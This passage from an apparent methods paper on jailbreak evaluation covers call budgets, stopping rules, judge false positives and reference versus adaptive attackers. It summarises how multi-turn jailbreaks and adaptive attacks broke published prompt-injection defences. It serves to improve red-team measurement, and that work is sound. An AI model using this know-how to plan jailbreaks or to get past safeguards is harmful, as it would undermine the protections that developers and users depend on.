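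*Fair ASR* excludes multi-turn attacks. The attacker may read earlier replies before writing its next prompt, but the target receives only the current prompt. The formula extends to conversations if each reply also depends on a history:

$$y_{i,b} = M(q_{i,b} \mid H_{i,b}).$$

Here $q_{i,b}$ is the message sent on call $b$, and $H_{i,b}$ is the history the target receives with it. The history is empty for a single-turn attack and for the first turn of any conversation. The number $b$ increases by one with each reply the target generates and does not reset on a retry or restart. In the earlier bookshop example, the chatbot named the murderer on the ninth target call, so the attack succeeds with a budget of ten calls but fails with a budget of five, even though the successful conversation was only two turns long.

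This definition makes very small budgets uninformative for some attackers. Crescendo opens with harmless questions by design, so its success rate after one call mainly shows that the attack has not properly started. Comparisons with single-turn attacks become useful once the budget covers the number of turns the attacker normally needs.

Some attacks also make target calls that don't appear in the transcript. After each turn, Chain of Attack calls the target again without the conversation history to get a reply for comparison. A study that counts only the replies in the conversation could therefore report ten interactions for a run that used 20 target calls.

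Foot-In-The-Door makes its hidden calls earlier, when it checks whether the target refuses its opening message. In MT-JailBench's budget experiment, this check allowed up to two attempts in the limited setting and up to ten with the original settings. The later component experiments left out this check but kept Chain of Attack's extra reply, so two attacks with the same cap on interactions could have called the target a different number of times.

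An attacker that learns from practice conversations uses target calls before the test begins. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train an attacker called TRACE, in some versions against the same target that they later test. To estimate how much each turn contributed to a success, the training program removes one earlier exchange at a time and has the target answer the last message again. This takes four more target calls for a successful five-turn conversation. Training calls serve many requests, so dividing them among the test requests would be arbitrary, but researchers can report them as a separate total.

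The accounting rules in *Fair ASR* cover most of these cases. *Fair ASR* counts refusals, blocked replies and replies generated during the attack's warm-up toward the budget. If one request to the provider returns ten independent replies, it counts as ten calls. Calls to the attacker model and to judges go into separate totals. A multi-turn version would also count every reply that the attacker deletes from the history or uses only for scoring.

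Technical errors such as server crashes should not count against the call budget, because they provide no information about the target's robustness. The program can resend the message and log the failure separately. A message blocked by a filter does use up a call, since the filter is part of the target and its refusal is a result.

Counting software failures as successful attacks can inflate an attacker's success rate. In a competition run by Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026, *Adaptive Adversaries*), the original scores counted 4,277 attacker wins in 18,422 runs, or 23.2%. These wins included 838 runs in which the target's software had crashed, timed out or returned an error. The researchers later excluded those runs, which left 3,439 wins in 17,584 runs, or 19.6%.

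### What further rounds add

The main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* measures how attack success grows with the number of tries. The targets are AI assistants doing tasks such as reviewing a paper or drafting replies to customers. The attacker controls part of the text the assistant reads and tries to make it break a rule of the task. A program checks the output for specific violations, such as revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target in 21 scenarios.

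Each run lasts up to 15 rounds. The attacker keeps its full history of attempts and replies, but the target starts every round with an empty history. Each round is therefore a restart that contains one turn, although the paper's title calls the benchmark multi-turn. The table shows the share of each target's 315 runs that had succeeded by each round.

| Rounds scored | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
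|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the paper's fuller July 2026 version. The ICML abstract by Jain and colleagues gives the same 0–1% for the first round and a slightly higher 8.3–19.0% for 15 rounds. By either set of figures, all three models would have looked almost invulnerable in a test that stopped after one message.

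Fifteen rounds were too few to show where the success rate levels off. Nine of the 30 successes against GPT-5.4 came after the tenth round. Attacks succeeded slightly more often against Opus than against GPT-5.4 at ten rounds and slightly less often at 15, but the difference at 15 could easily be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues calculated the rates for shorter budgets from the same 15-round runs. This avoids running a new test for each budget, but the one-round result does not show what an attacker limited to one round could do. Such an attacker might send its most promising message immediately, whereas one with 15 rounds can begin by probing. Reading smaller budgets from a longer run is valid only if the attacker would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit. Crescendo meets this condition if its retry rule stays fixed and only the total number of calls changes. MT-JailBench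 changed both the retry rule and the total number of calls, so it had to run the attacks again.

A second experiment tested whether the gain came from extra tries or from what the attacker learned. With 15 tries per run across three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. Without that history, it succeeded in none of 36. Eleven of the 13 successes came from Opus, so the benefit of memory may depend on the attacker model. In this test, unlike the repeated-request experiments on Llama 2, trying again without feedback gave no measurable benefit. The specification of a reference attacker therefore has to fix what the attacker remembers after a restart, because two attackers with the same number of calls can have very different success rates.

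The researchers also varied the target's memory. Opus attacked three targets in three scenarios, and 31 of 54 runs (57.4%) succeeded when the target began each round with no memory of earlier ones. With the same attacker instructions, 17 of 54 runs (31.5%) succeeded when the target kept the earlier exchanges. The attacker might have been at a disadvantage there because its instructions described a target without memory, but instructions written for a continuing conversation did even worse, with 8 successes in 54 runs (14.8%).

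A longer conversation history can make a target harder to attack, at least when the history contains the attacker's failed attempts. Many multi-turn attackers avoid this by deleting a refused message before they retry. A target call in a continuing conversation is not equivalent to one in a new conversation, so researchers need to report how many conversations the attacker used and which failed exchanges stayed in the history.

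### Target calls or computation

Target calls treat every reply as equally expensive. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring an attack in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. They compare this with the way cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens, they use the approximation

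$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2NL.$$

They add up this cost for the target, the attacker model and the judge, then plot the success rate against the total.

Their results show that a simple query count can miss large differences in computation. On HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B, an attack based on fixed templates took an average of 23 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, while PAIR took 39 trillion and GCG took 400 trillion. GCG needed so many because it tests 128 possible changes to the prompt at every step, but the study's ten-query limit counted each step as one query.

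Computation also depends on the length of a conversation. Suppose each message has 100 tokens and each reply 300. On the fifth turn, the target reads 1,700 tokens and writes 300. Over all five turns, it processes 6,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 for five separate prompts, though software that stores its work on earlier turns can avoid most of the difference. Ehghaghi and colleagues study only single prompts and calculate the target's computation from the length of its reply. Applied unchanged to conversations, that rule would leave out the computation needed to process earlier turns.

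The measure includes the computation needed to run the target, so a larger model looks harder to attack even if it refuses no more often. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the 0.5-billion one. The larger model did resist more attacks, but it also has 14 times as many parameters. Someone attacking a hosted model pays the provider's price and may not care how much computation the provider uses. He et al. add that outsiders usually cannot calculate the figure for closed models, because companies do not publish what the formula requires.

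The judge can also account for most of the total compute. The study's judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which takes about 32 trillion operations. A 7-billion-parameter target that writes 250 tokens uses about 3.5 trillion. With a smaller judge, the same attack would appear to use much less compute. The total should include the compute of an in-loop judge, because that judge is part of the attacker, but not the compute of an outcome judge that runs only to produce the published score.

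Target calls are therefore the better main limit for a reference attacker. This limit doesn't count attacker calls, which matters more when researchers compare attackers than when they run the same attacker program against different targets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ReNeLLM attack reached a 60% success rate with one target call per request but an average of 17.5 attacker calls, because it rewrites a prompt several times before sending it. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls on average. Neither attack is more efficient overall, and a single combined score would hide this tradeoff.

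Researchers can easily record attacker calls and tokens alongside target calls, but reconstructing these counts later is unreliable. Jain and colleagues had no usage records for their 945 runs, so they estimated the total from the length of the text. Their estimate was 98 to 126 million tokens, depending on how many characters they assumed per token, and it excludes any messages the software resent automatically.

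A five-turn reference attacker could be capped at 50 target calls per request, with results published at 5, 10, 20 and 50 calls. Testing one target on 159 requests would then take at most 7,950 calls, and fewer if attacks succeed early. A team that can make only 20 calls per request could still compare its results at 5, 10 and 20 calls, as long as its attacker follows the same rules for retries and restarts.

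### Giving single-turn attacks the same number of calls

Papers often present a higher success rate over several turns as evidence that conversation weakens a target. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports 86% success over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and attributes the gain to gradual steering and feedback. But five turns also involve five calls to the target, and five independent single-turn tries at 35% each would succeed on up to 88% of requests, so extra tries could account for much of the gain.

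The comparison in *MultiBreak* has a related problem. It gives each method one try, but a try is a whole conversation for the multi-turn method and a single prompt for the other, so a six-turn conversation uses six target calls. The earlier calls add context, and if the judge scores every reply instead of only the last, they also give the attacker more chances to succeed. A fair comparison has to report the number of scored replies as well as the number of calls.

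*Not All Turns Matter* comes closer to an equal comparison because it gives its single-turn baselines roughly as many target calls as its five-turn attacks. The table shows some of its results on HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
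| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack that builds up a library of strategies, beat both multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack and Crescendo, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On gpt-oss-20b, both multi-turn attacks beat both single-turn ones. Crescendo's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo there was about 11 requests out of 159. ActorAttack's lead is less certain, because the stricter judge in the SEMA study rejected nearly all of the final replies that ActorAttack got from gpt-oss-20b.

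The same paper also tested whether earlier turns contribute to a success. It removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations and had the target answer the last message again. The attack then failed in 47.1% of cases. Some of these failures may be chance, since a new reply can differ even with the full history. Regenerating the last reply without removing anything would show how often the attack fails by chance.

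With the same number of calls, the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn attacks depends on the target and the attacks chosen, so these results do not support a general claim that multi-turn attacks are stronger. To measure the advantage, researchers can have the same attacker model write single-turn prompts, let it read the earlier replies, and give it the same number of target calls and scored replies as in the multi-turn test.

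## Stopping rules and judges

Many attacks end before they use up their budget, at a point set by a stopping rule that usually depends on a judge's verdict. Two studies can therefore get different success rates with the same messages and budget, because one attacker stopped at a reply where the other would have continued.

### When an attack ends

An attacker can stop at the first reply its judge accepts, or it can play on to the last turn regardless. Researchers also have to choose which replies may count as a success. For a harmful request $x$, a conversation of $T$ turns and an outcome judge $J$ that returns 1 or 0, the two usual rules are

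$$S_{\text{final}} = J(r_T, x), \qquad S_{\text{any}} = \max_{1 \le t \le T} J(r_t, x).$$

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a range of attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. The table shows averages over five targets, with HarmBench's classifier as the outcome judge.

| Attack | In-loop judge | Average turns | Success on the final turn | Success on any of the first ten turns |
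|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | No | 10.0 | 17.6% | 63.0% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | No | 9.1 | 31.7% | 42.4% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 6.3 | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| X-Teaming | Yes | 3.5 | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| SEMA | No | 7.0 | 67.4% | 83.8% |

Crescendo leads GOAT by 25 points under the final-turn rule and trails it by 15 under the any-turn rule. GOAT has no in-loop judge to stop it, so it continues for ten turns even if the target gives a harmful answer on the fourth, and the target's last reply is often harmless. Crescendo stops when its judge rates the attack a success, so the target's last reply is usually the most harmful one.

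The any-turn rule favours attackers that hold long conversations. On AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, SEMA always used seven turns and succeeded on 88.6% of requests. SEMA-Auto, its successor, used 2.7 turns on average and succeeded on 87.0%. When Feng and colleagues counted only the first three turns of each conversation, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 85.1% of requests and SEMA on 82.2%.

The success threshold also matters, because an attacker with a low one stops at a weak answer when another turn might have produced a better one. SEMA-Auto's attacker model learns to recognise success and end the conversation itself, without a separate in-loop judge. Raising its success threshold in training from 0.7 to 0.95 lengthened its attacks from about one turn to 2.5.

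Attackers also need a rule for when to stop. They can stop after several refusals, when the replies no longer get closer to the request, or only when the budget runs out. Stopping early saves target calls but may miss late successes, such as those against GPT-5.4 in the 15-round test. An attack abandoned after three refusals and one that failed after 50 calls both count as failures in the published rate, so the program should record why each attack ended.

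### How the five attacks in MT-JailBench stop

All five attacks can end when their own judge reports a success. They differ in what they do until then.

| Attack | What triggers another try at a turn | What happens if the last turn fails |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | The judge gives the lowest of five scores | The attack ends |
| Chain of Attack | The reply is not closer to the harmful request than both comparison replies | The original version continues until it succeeds or runs out of resources |
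| Foot-In-The-Door | The reply contains a standard refusal phrase | The attack ends |
| ActorBreaker | A separate yes/no judge detects a refusal | It restarts with another actor, using up to five |
| X-Teaming | The score does not beat the best one so far | It restarts with another strategy, using up to ten |

The original Chain of Attack has no natural end, so its resource cap largely determines how many chances it gets. It can also return to an earlier turn when a reply is further from the request than both comparison replies. X-Teaming treats a lack of progress as a failure, so it can use calls on retries even when the target hasn't refused anything. Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door can finish with most of their budget unused, because they complete five turns in five calls when the target answers every question harmlessly.

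ActorBreaker uses one judge to detect refusals and another to score harm. Replacing either could change the conversation, so naming only one judge doesn't fully describe the attack.

### Why the two judges need separate records

The in-loop judge is part of the attacker's configuration because its verdicts affect which messages the target receives. The outcome judge is part of the measurement, so researchers can replace it after the run and rescore the same replies without querying the target again. A scorer counts as part of the attacker if replacing it could have changed any message or when the attack stopped.

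Feng and colleagues follow this division, treating the in-loop judge as part of each attack because some attacks use its written comments to compose the next message. They could not reproduce Chain of Attack's judge faithfully because its instructions in the original paper differed from those in the released code. They used another judge instead, which makes their version a different attacker.

When the same scorer decides both when to stop the attack and whether it succeeded, the attack stops at any reply the scorer accepts by mistake, and the published rate counts that mistake as a success. The final-turn rule does not prevent this, because the accepted reply becomes the final turn. Feng and colleagues add that a language model can give different verdicts on the same reply even at a temperature of 0, so a longer attack also has more chances of having a reply accepted by mistake.

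Their results contain some evidence of this bias. Two trained attackers, TRACE and TROJail, use HarmBench's classifier as their in-loop judge. Switching the outcome judge from a prompted language model to that classifier raised their average success rates on AdvBench by 21 and 14 points. The same switch raised the rates of Crescendo and X-Teaming, which use GPT-4o in the loop, by only eight and five points. Against Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE had a higher success rate than SEMA-Auto with HarmBench's classifier as the outcome judge (97.7% to 95.6%), but a lower one with the language model (76.3% to 87.1%).

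The pattern was weaker on HarmBench's own requests, where TRACE gained 31 points and SEMA-Auto, which does not stop on that classifier, gained 28. TRACE also used the classifier as its training reward, so both its training and its stopping rule may have contributed to the AdvBench difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller effect in their repeated-sampling experiment on Llama 2. The success rate was only modestly lower when a separate scorer selected the most promising reply than when the outcome judge both selected and scored it. However, the attack's developers had trained the scorer and the judge in the same way, on different examples from the same source. The two probably made similar mistakes, so the small difference is weak evidence that one scorer can safely do both jobs.

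Separate judges create a different problem when their standards differ. Suppose the bookshop chatbot reveals that the murderer is a relative of the victim. A lenient in-loop judge counts this as a success and ends the attack, but the outcome judge requires a name and records a failure. The attacker might have obtained the name on the next turn. The two judges should therefore apply the same definition of success, even though they are different models.

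A study that fixes this by resuming the attack whenever the outcome judge rejects a reply would need a new outcome judge, because the original one would then influence the conversation and become a second in-loop judge.

### How false successes accumulate

The formula for repeated tries also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, an attack that obtains only harmless replies still has a $1-0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ chance of being counted as a success after ten replies and a $1-0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ chance after fifty.

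These errors also hide differences between targets. Suppose an attacker with 50 target calls can really break one target on 10% of requests and another on 50%. If the judge recognises every real success and the remaining requests use all 50 calls, the expected published rates are

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.64 \approx 67\%, \qquad 0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.64 \approx 82\%.$$

A 40-point difference shrinks to about 15 points. The judge's errors affect the more robust target more, because more of the attacks against it run to the end of the budget.

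*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreak conversations, is more optimistic, estimating a chance of about 5% that a severe false verdict creates a success in attacks averaging 4.5 turns. It concludes that about 95% of the reported successes are genuine. But this calculation applies the 5% only once per attack. If 5% is the error rate for each reply, the chance of at least one such error over 4.5 replies is $1-0.95^{4.5} \approx 21\%$.

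The share of reported successes that are false also depends on how often the attack really works, so even that figure would not be enough to calculate it. If 20 of 100 attacks truly succeeded and 21% of the other 80 were wrongly reported as successes, about 17 of the 37 reported successes would be false.

But a judge's errors are rarely independent. Replies about the same request share a topic and often a style, so a judge that misjudges one is more likely to misjudge the next. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 20% of harmless replies on a tenth of the requests and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average error rate is still 2%, but false successes now level off at 10% of requests.

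| Harmless replies scored | Independent errors | Errors confined to a tenth of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |

Correlation therefore lowers the total for a given average error rate, but it makes the mistakes harder to notice. They recur on the same requests in every run, so repeating the experiment with new seeds would not expose them.

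An attacker that revises its messages to get higher scores can also raise the judge's error rate, because it may find replies that the judge overrates instead of replies that are more harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, tracked several single-turn attacks as they progressed. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat, which suggests that further optimisation was not making the replies more harmful.

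A second judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies, and the second scores only the reply at which the first stopped the attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that an attack with 50 harmless replies passes both judges is $0.64 \times 0.02$, or about 1.3%. If the second judge instead accepts half the harmless replies that the first wrongly accepted, the chance is 32%.

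The audit found strong signs of such shared errors. Its researchers collected 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful, had people label them, and tested four other judges on them. One of the four was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on replies that the other three had all got wrong. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the human labels. The 54% was measured only on replies that a judge had already marked as harmful, so it does not mean that judges are no better than chance on ordinary refusals.

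### MT-JailBench's cross-check

Zhang and colleagues rescored the attacks they had run with the original settings and up to 50 interactions, this time counting a request as a success only if all three judges agreed. The table shows each attack's success rate according to its own judge, then its rate when all three had to agree.

| Target | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-In-The-Door | X-Teaming |
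|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% → 64.8% | 92.5% → 49.1% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 86.8% → 17.6% | 87.9% → 72.6% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% → 19.0% | 81.1% → 20.8% | 35.2% → 25.8% | 71.1% → 12.0% | 56.6% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.3% → 64.8% | 97.5% → 44.0% | 59.8% → 37.1% | 92.5% → 23.3% | 89.9% → 79.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0% → 52.8% | 83.7% → 41.5% | 52.2% → 29.6% | 93.1% → 25.2% | 76.6% → 59.5% |

On GPT-4o, Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, or from 138 successful requests to 28. Chain of Attack's success rate fell by 43 percentage points. Both attacks came with their own yes/no judge, while the other three attacks used the stricter five-point judge.

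The two yes/no judges usually reported similar success rates, except for Foot-In-The-Door, where Chain of Attack's judge reported less than half the rate that Foot-In-The-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it. The replies probably matter too, because Foot-In-The-Door advances by small steps and may collect many partial answers that count as successes under one judge's instructions but not the other's.

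The wording of the judges' instructions allows such disagreements. The instructions for Chain of Attack's judge require a reply that fully answers the harmful request, but they include an example of an accepted reply that first refuses and then offers something related.

The cross-checked figures are not true success rates either. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share mistakes. Requiring all three to agree also rejects a real success whenever one of them misses it. An attack that stopped as soon as its own judge accepted an answer might have produced one that all three accepted if it had continued. Foot-In-The-Door might score above 17.6% with a stricter in-loop judge, but that change would make it a different attacker.

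### The ranking with budget and judge controlled

Zhang and colleagues then combined the stricter scoring with the limit of ten interactions. The table gives averages over the four targets, with each attack's rank in brackets.

| Attack | Own judge, original budget | Three judges, original budget | Three judges, ten interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 58% (4) | 50% (2) | 49% (1) |
| X-Teaming | 78% (3) | 62% (1) | 46% (2) |
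| Chain of Attack | 89% (1) | 39% (3) | 33% (3) |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86% (2) | 20% (5) | 19% (4) |
| ActorBreaker | 53% (5) | 34% (4) | 17% (5) |

Crescendo did not improve, but it moved from fourth place to first because the other attacks depended more on a lenient judge, a large budget or both. Almost all of Foot-In-The-Door's loss came from the change of judges. ActorBreaker lost 19 points to the stricter scoring and another 17 to the smaller budget.

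The order of the top two is uncertain because they were only four to eight points apart on each target, and with 159 requests the standard error of each difference is around five points. Chain of Attack's fall from first place is much better supported, since it trailed Crescendo by 23 points on both GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

The choice of outcome judge can also change how targets rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same jailbreak had success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT. Success rates on newer targets also depend on the judge. Feng and colleagues trained a version of SEMA-Auto against GPT-6 Astra, and its success rate on HarmBench requests was 38.4% when scored by HarmBench's classifier but 18.9% when scored by the prompted language model.

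### Scoring an attack again

Before the run, researchers can write down the in-loop judge, the score that ends an attack, the rule for giving up, and which replies may count as successes. If they wait until they have seen the results to decide whether a success can come on any turn or only on the final one, they can pick whichever rule favours their attack.

During the run, the program needs to store every reply (including those it deletes from the conversation), every verdict, and the reason the attack ended, so that researchers can correct errors later.

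*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a fast scorer to guide the attack and decide when to stop. A separate panel of five models from different companies then scores each apparent success, and at least four must agree. The study keeps every judge's verdict, so others can apply a different rule later. In an earlier panel of three, one judge approved 99–100% of the replies it received, so it added almost nothing.

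Checking only apparent successes controls false positives but cannot find harmful replies that the in-loop judge missed. Scoring every stored reply would find some of them but give the outcome judge many more chances to make a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to use the confirmed successes as the main result and score every reply in a random sample of failed attacks.

People then need to check some of the verdicts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, records how often each pair of its three judges agrees. It treats disagreement as a sign of a borderline reply, unclear instructions, or interference from a judge's own safety training. Replies that the judges disagree on are worth reading first, but the sample should also include some that they agree on. In one SEMA-Auto conversation, GPT-6 Astra called an earlier reply a "non-operational overview", yet all three judges counted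 the final reply as a jailbreak. The paper prints only the beginning and end of each reply, so a reader can't tell whether the judges were right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several replies that the judge accepts for each request, because the judge may be wrong about any one of them. Collecting more replies takes more target calls and changes when the attack stops, so researchers have to build it into the stopping rule from the start. The paper also corrects a published success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people confirm as harmful. After this correction, Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison of attacks.

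That correction leaves out successes that the judge missed. A random sample of failed attacks can supply them. If $p$ is the share of judged successes that people confirm and $m$ is the share of judged failures that turn out to be real successes, the estimate is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \mathrm{ASR}\cdot p + (1-\mathrm{ASR})\cdot m.$$

With a published rate of 60%, $p = 80\%$ and $m = 5\%$, the corrected rate is 50%. Each attacker and target needs its own sample, and the samples have to be large enough. If people confirm 40 of 50 randomly chosen successes, the 95% margin of error on $p$ is about 11 points.

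## A standard reference attacker or the strongest attacker available

Once a team has fixed an attacker's model, instructions, code, budget and judges, other teams can reuse that attacker as a reference. Many security researchers think a fixed attacker is the wrong test, because real attackers change their methods when the first ones fail. These researchers want evaluators to tune the attack to each target and publish the best result they can get.

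### The case for a reference attacker

With a fixed attacker, researchers can attribute a difference in success rates to the targets. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives this as a reason for using one open-weight attacker model against every AI agent tested. If a team spends a month tuning an attack on one model and an afternoon on another, the second model's lower rate may reflect only the shorter effort.

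Other teams can also repeat a test that uses a standard reference attacker. A tuned attack is harder to repeat because it depends on its designers' skill and may exploit a weakness that the developer has since fixed. A laboratory that runs the same reference attacker on each new release can see whether an update made the model easier to break.

A reference test uses a fixed number of requests and target calls, so its cost is known in advance. An adaptive test has no set stopping point. If a week of tuning fails, the target may be robust, or the team may need another week. High costs also limit which targets get tested. Damianakis and Psounis left out the strongest frontier models because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

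### The case for the strongest attacker

A real attacker needs only one method that works. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attackers that a target $M$ may face, its vulnerability is the highest success rate that any of them can reach:

$$\mathrm{ASR}^*(M) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(a, M) \;\ge\; \mathrm{ASR}(a_{\text{ref}}, M).$$

The reference attacker $a_{\text{ref}}$ gives a lower bound on a target's true vulnerability, so it can rank two targets in the wrong order. Suppose a reference attacker gets one bookshop chatbot to reveal the ending of a novel on 20% of requests and gets another to do so on 30%. If the best attackers reach 90% and 40%, a shop that chose the first chatbot for its lower rate against the reference attacker chose the more vulnerable one.

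Fang and colleagues found a target with this kind of hidden weakness when they ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models. The attacks had an average success rate of 9.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, and half of them never succeeded. Yet one attack succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. Most of the attacks, used alone, would have made this model look very safe. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, all 30 attacks had a success rate of at least 50%, so any one of them would have revealed its weakness.

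*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Computer security has long used this standard. The paper adds that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Evaluators can only try as hard as possible to break it and report that they failed, so the failure of a weak attack is little evidence of robustness.

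### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers faced the same choice. Their attacks alter an image slightly so that the model mislabels it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. Over the next few years, Athalye, Tramèr, Carlini and others repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. They concluded that anyone who proposes a defence should test it with attacks designed for that defence.

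The field also developed a shared test, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. It combines several different attacks that need no tuning. RobustBench, a benchmark from the same year, used it to compare defences under common conditions. AutoAttack gave researchers a demanding minimum test, but they still needed adaptive attacks for defences it might not suit.

This precedent supports a shared test for language models, but an equally strong one will be harder to build. As Nasr and colleagues explain, algorithms that need little compute break image classifiers far more reliably than people can. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and experts routinely beat them. GCG, for example, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a 20-token string. A reference attacker for language models is therefore likely to fall further short of the strongest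 attacker than AutoAttack did.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work, gave it ample computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

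Most of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
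| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who relied on those figures would have thought these defences stopped nearly all attacks.

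In an online competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers also broke every defence they faced. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one person succeeded. The human result combines the attempts of many people, so it does not mean that a typical participant would beat the program.

The results are strong evidence that these defences can fail, but they do not show how much of the increase came from tailoring the attack. The adaptive attackers also had more tries and, in some tests, more information. Against the filters, for example, the search had access to the filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user might not have.

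These effects are easiest to separate in the case of MELON. An automated search reached a 76% attack success rate without information about the defence, and 95% with knowledge of its design. Persistent search without a tailored plan was therefore enough to find most of the vulnerability. A live reference attacker with a reasonable budget might also have found much of it, but the benchmark's fixed attacks did not.

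Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's evaluation and used different attacks. PIGuard's 71% may mean it is stronger than the other filters or that the attack was less suited to it. The experiment shows whether each defence can be broken, but a company choosing between two defences would need a different test.

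### Whether target rankings survive a change of attacker

The case for a reference attacker is stronger if different attackers rank targets in roughly the same order. The test of 21 models by Zhang and colleagues can be used to check this because Crescendo and X-Teaming had the same attacker model, requests, budget and judge, and differed only in the attack program. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest success rate, and the ranks are based on unrounded rates.

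| Target | Crescendo | Rank | X-Teaming | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 1 | 0.6% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 2 | 32.7% | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 3 | 23.3% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 4 | 3.1% | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% | 5 | 39.6% | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 42.1% | 6 | 37.7% | 5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.4% | 7 | 46.5% | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 8 | 62.3% | 15 |
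| Llama-3-8B | 57.9% | 9 | 47.8% | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.5% | 10 | 47.8% | 10 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 62.9% | 11.5 | 67.7% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 11.5 | 40.3% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.5% | 13 | 56.0% | 12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64.8% | 14.5 | 59.8% | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 14.5 | 73.0% | 18 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 65.4% | 16 | 57.9% | 13 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.6% | 17 | 74.2% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 18 | 53.5% | 11 |
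| Qwen 3 30B | 74.2% | 19 | 62.4% | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 20 | 81.8% | 20 |
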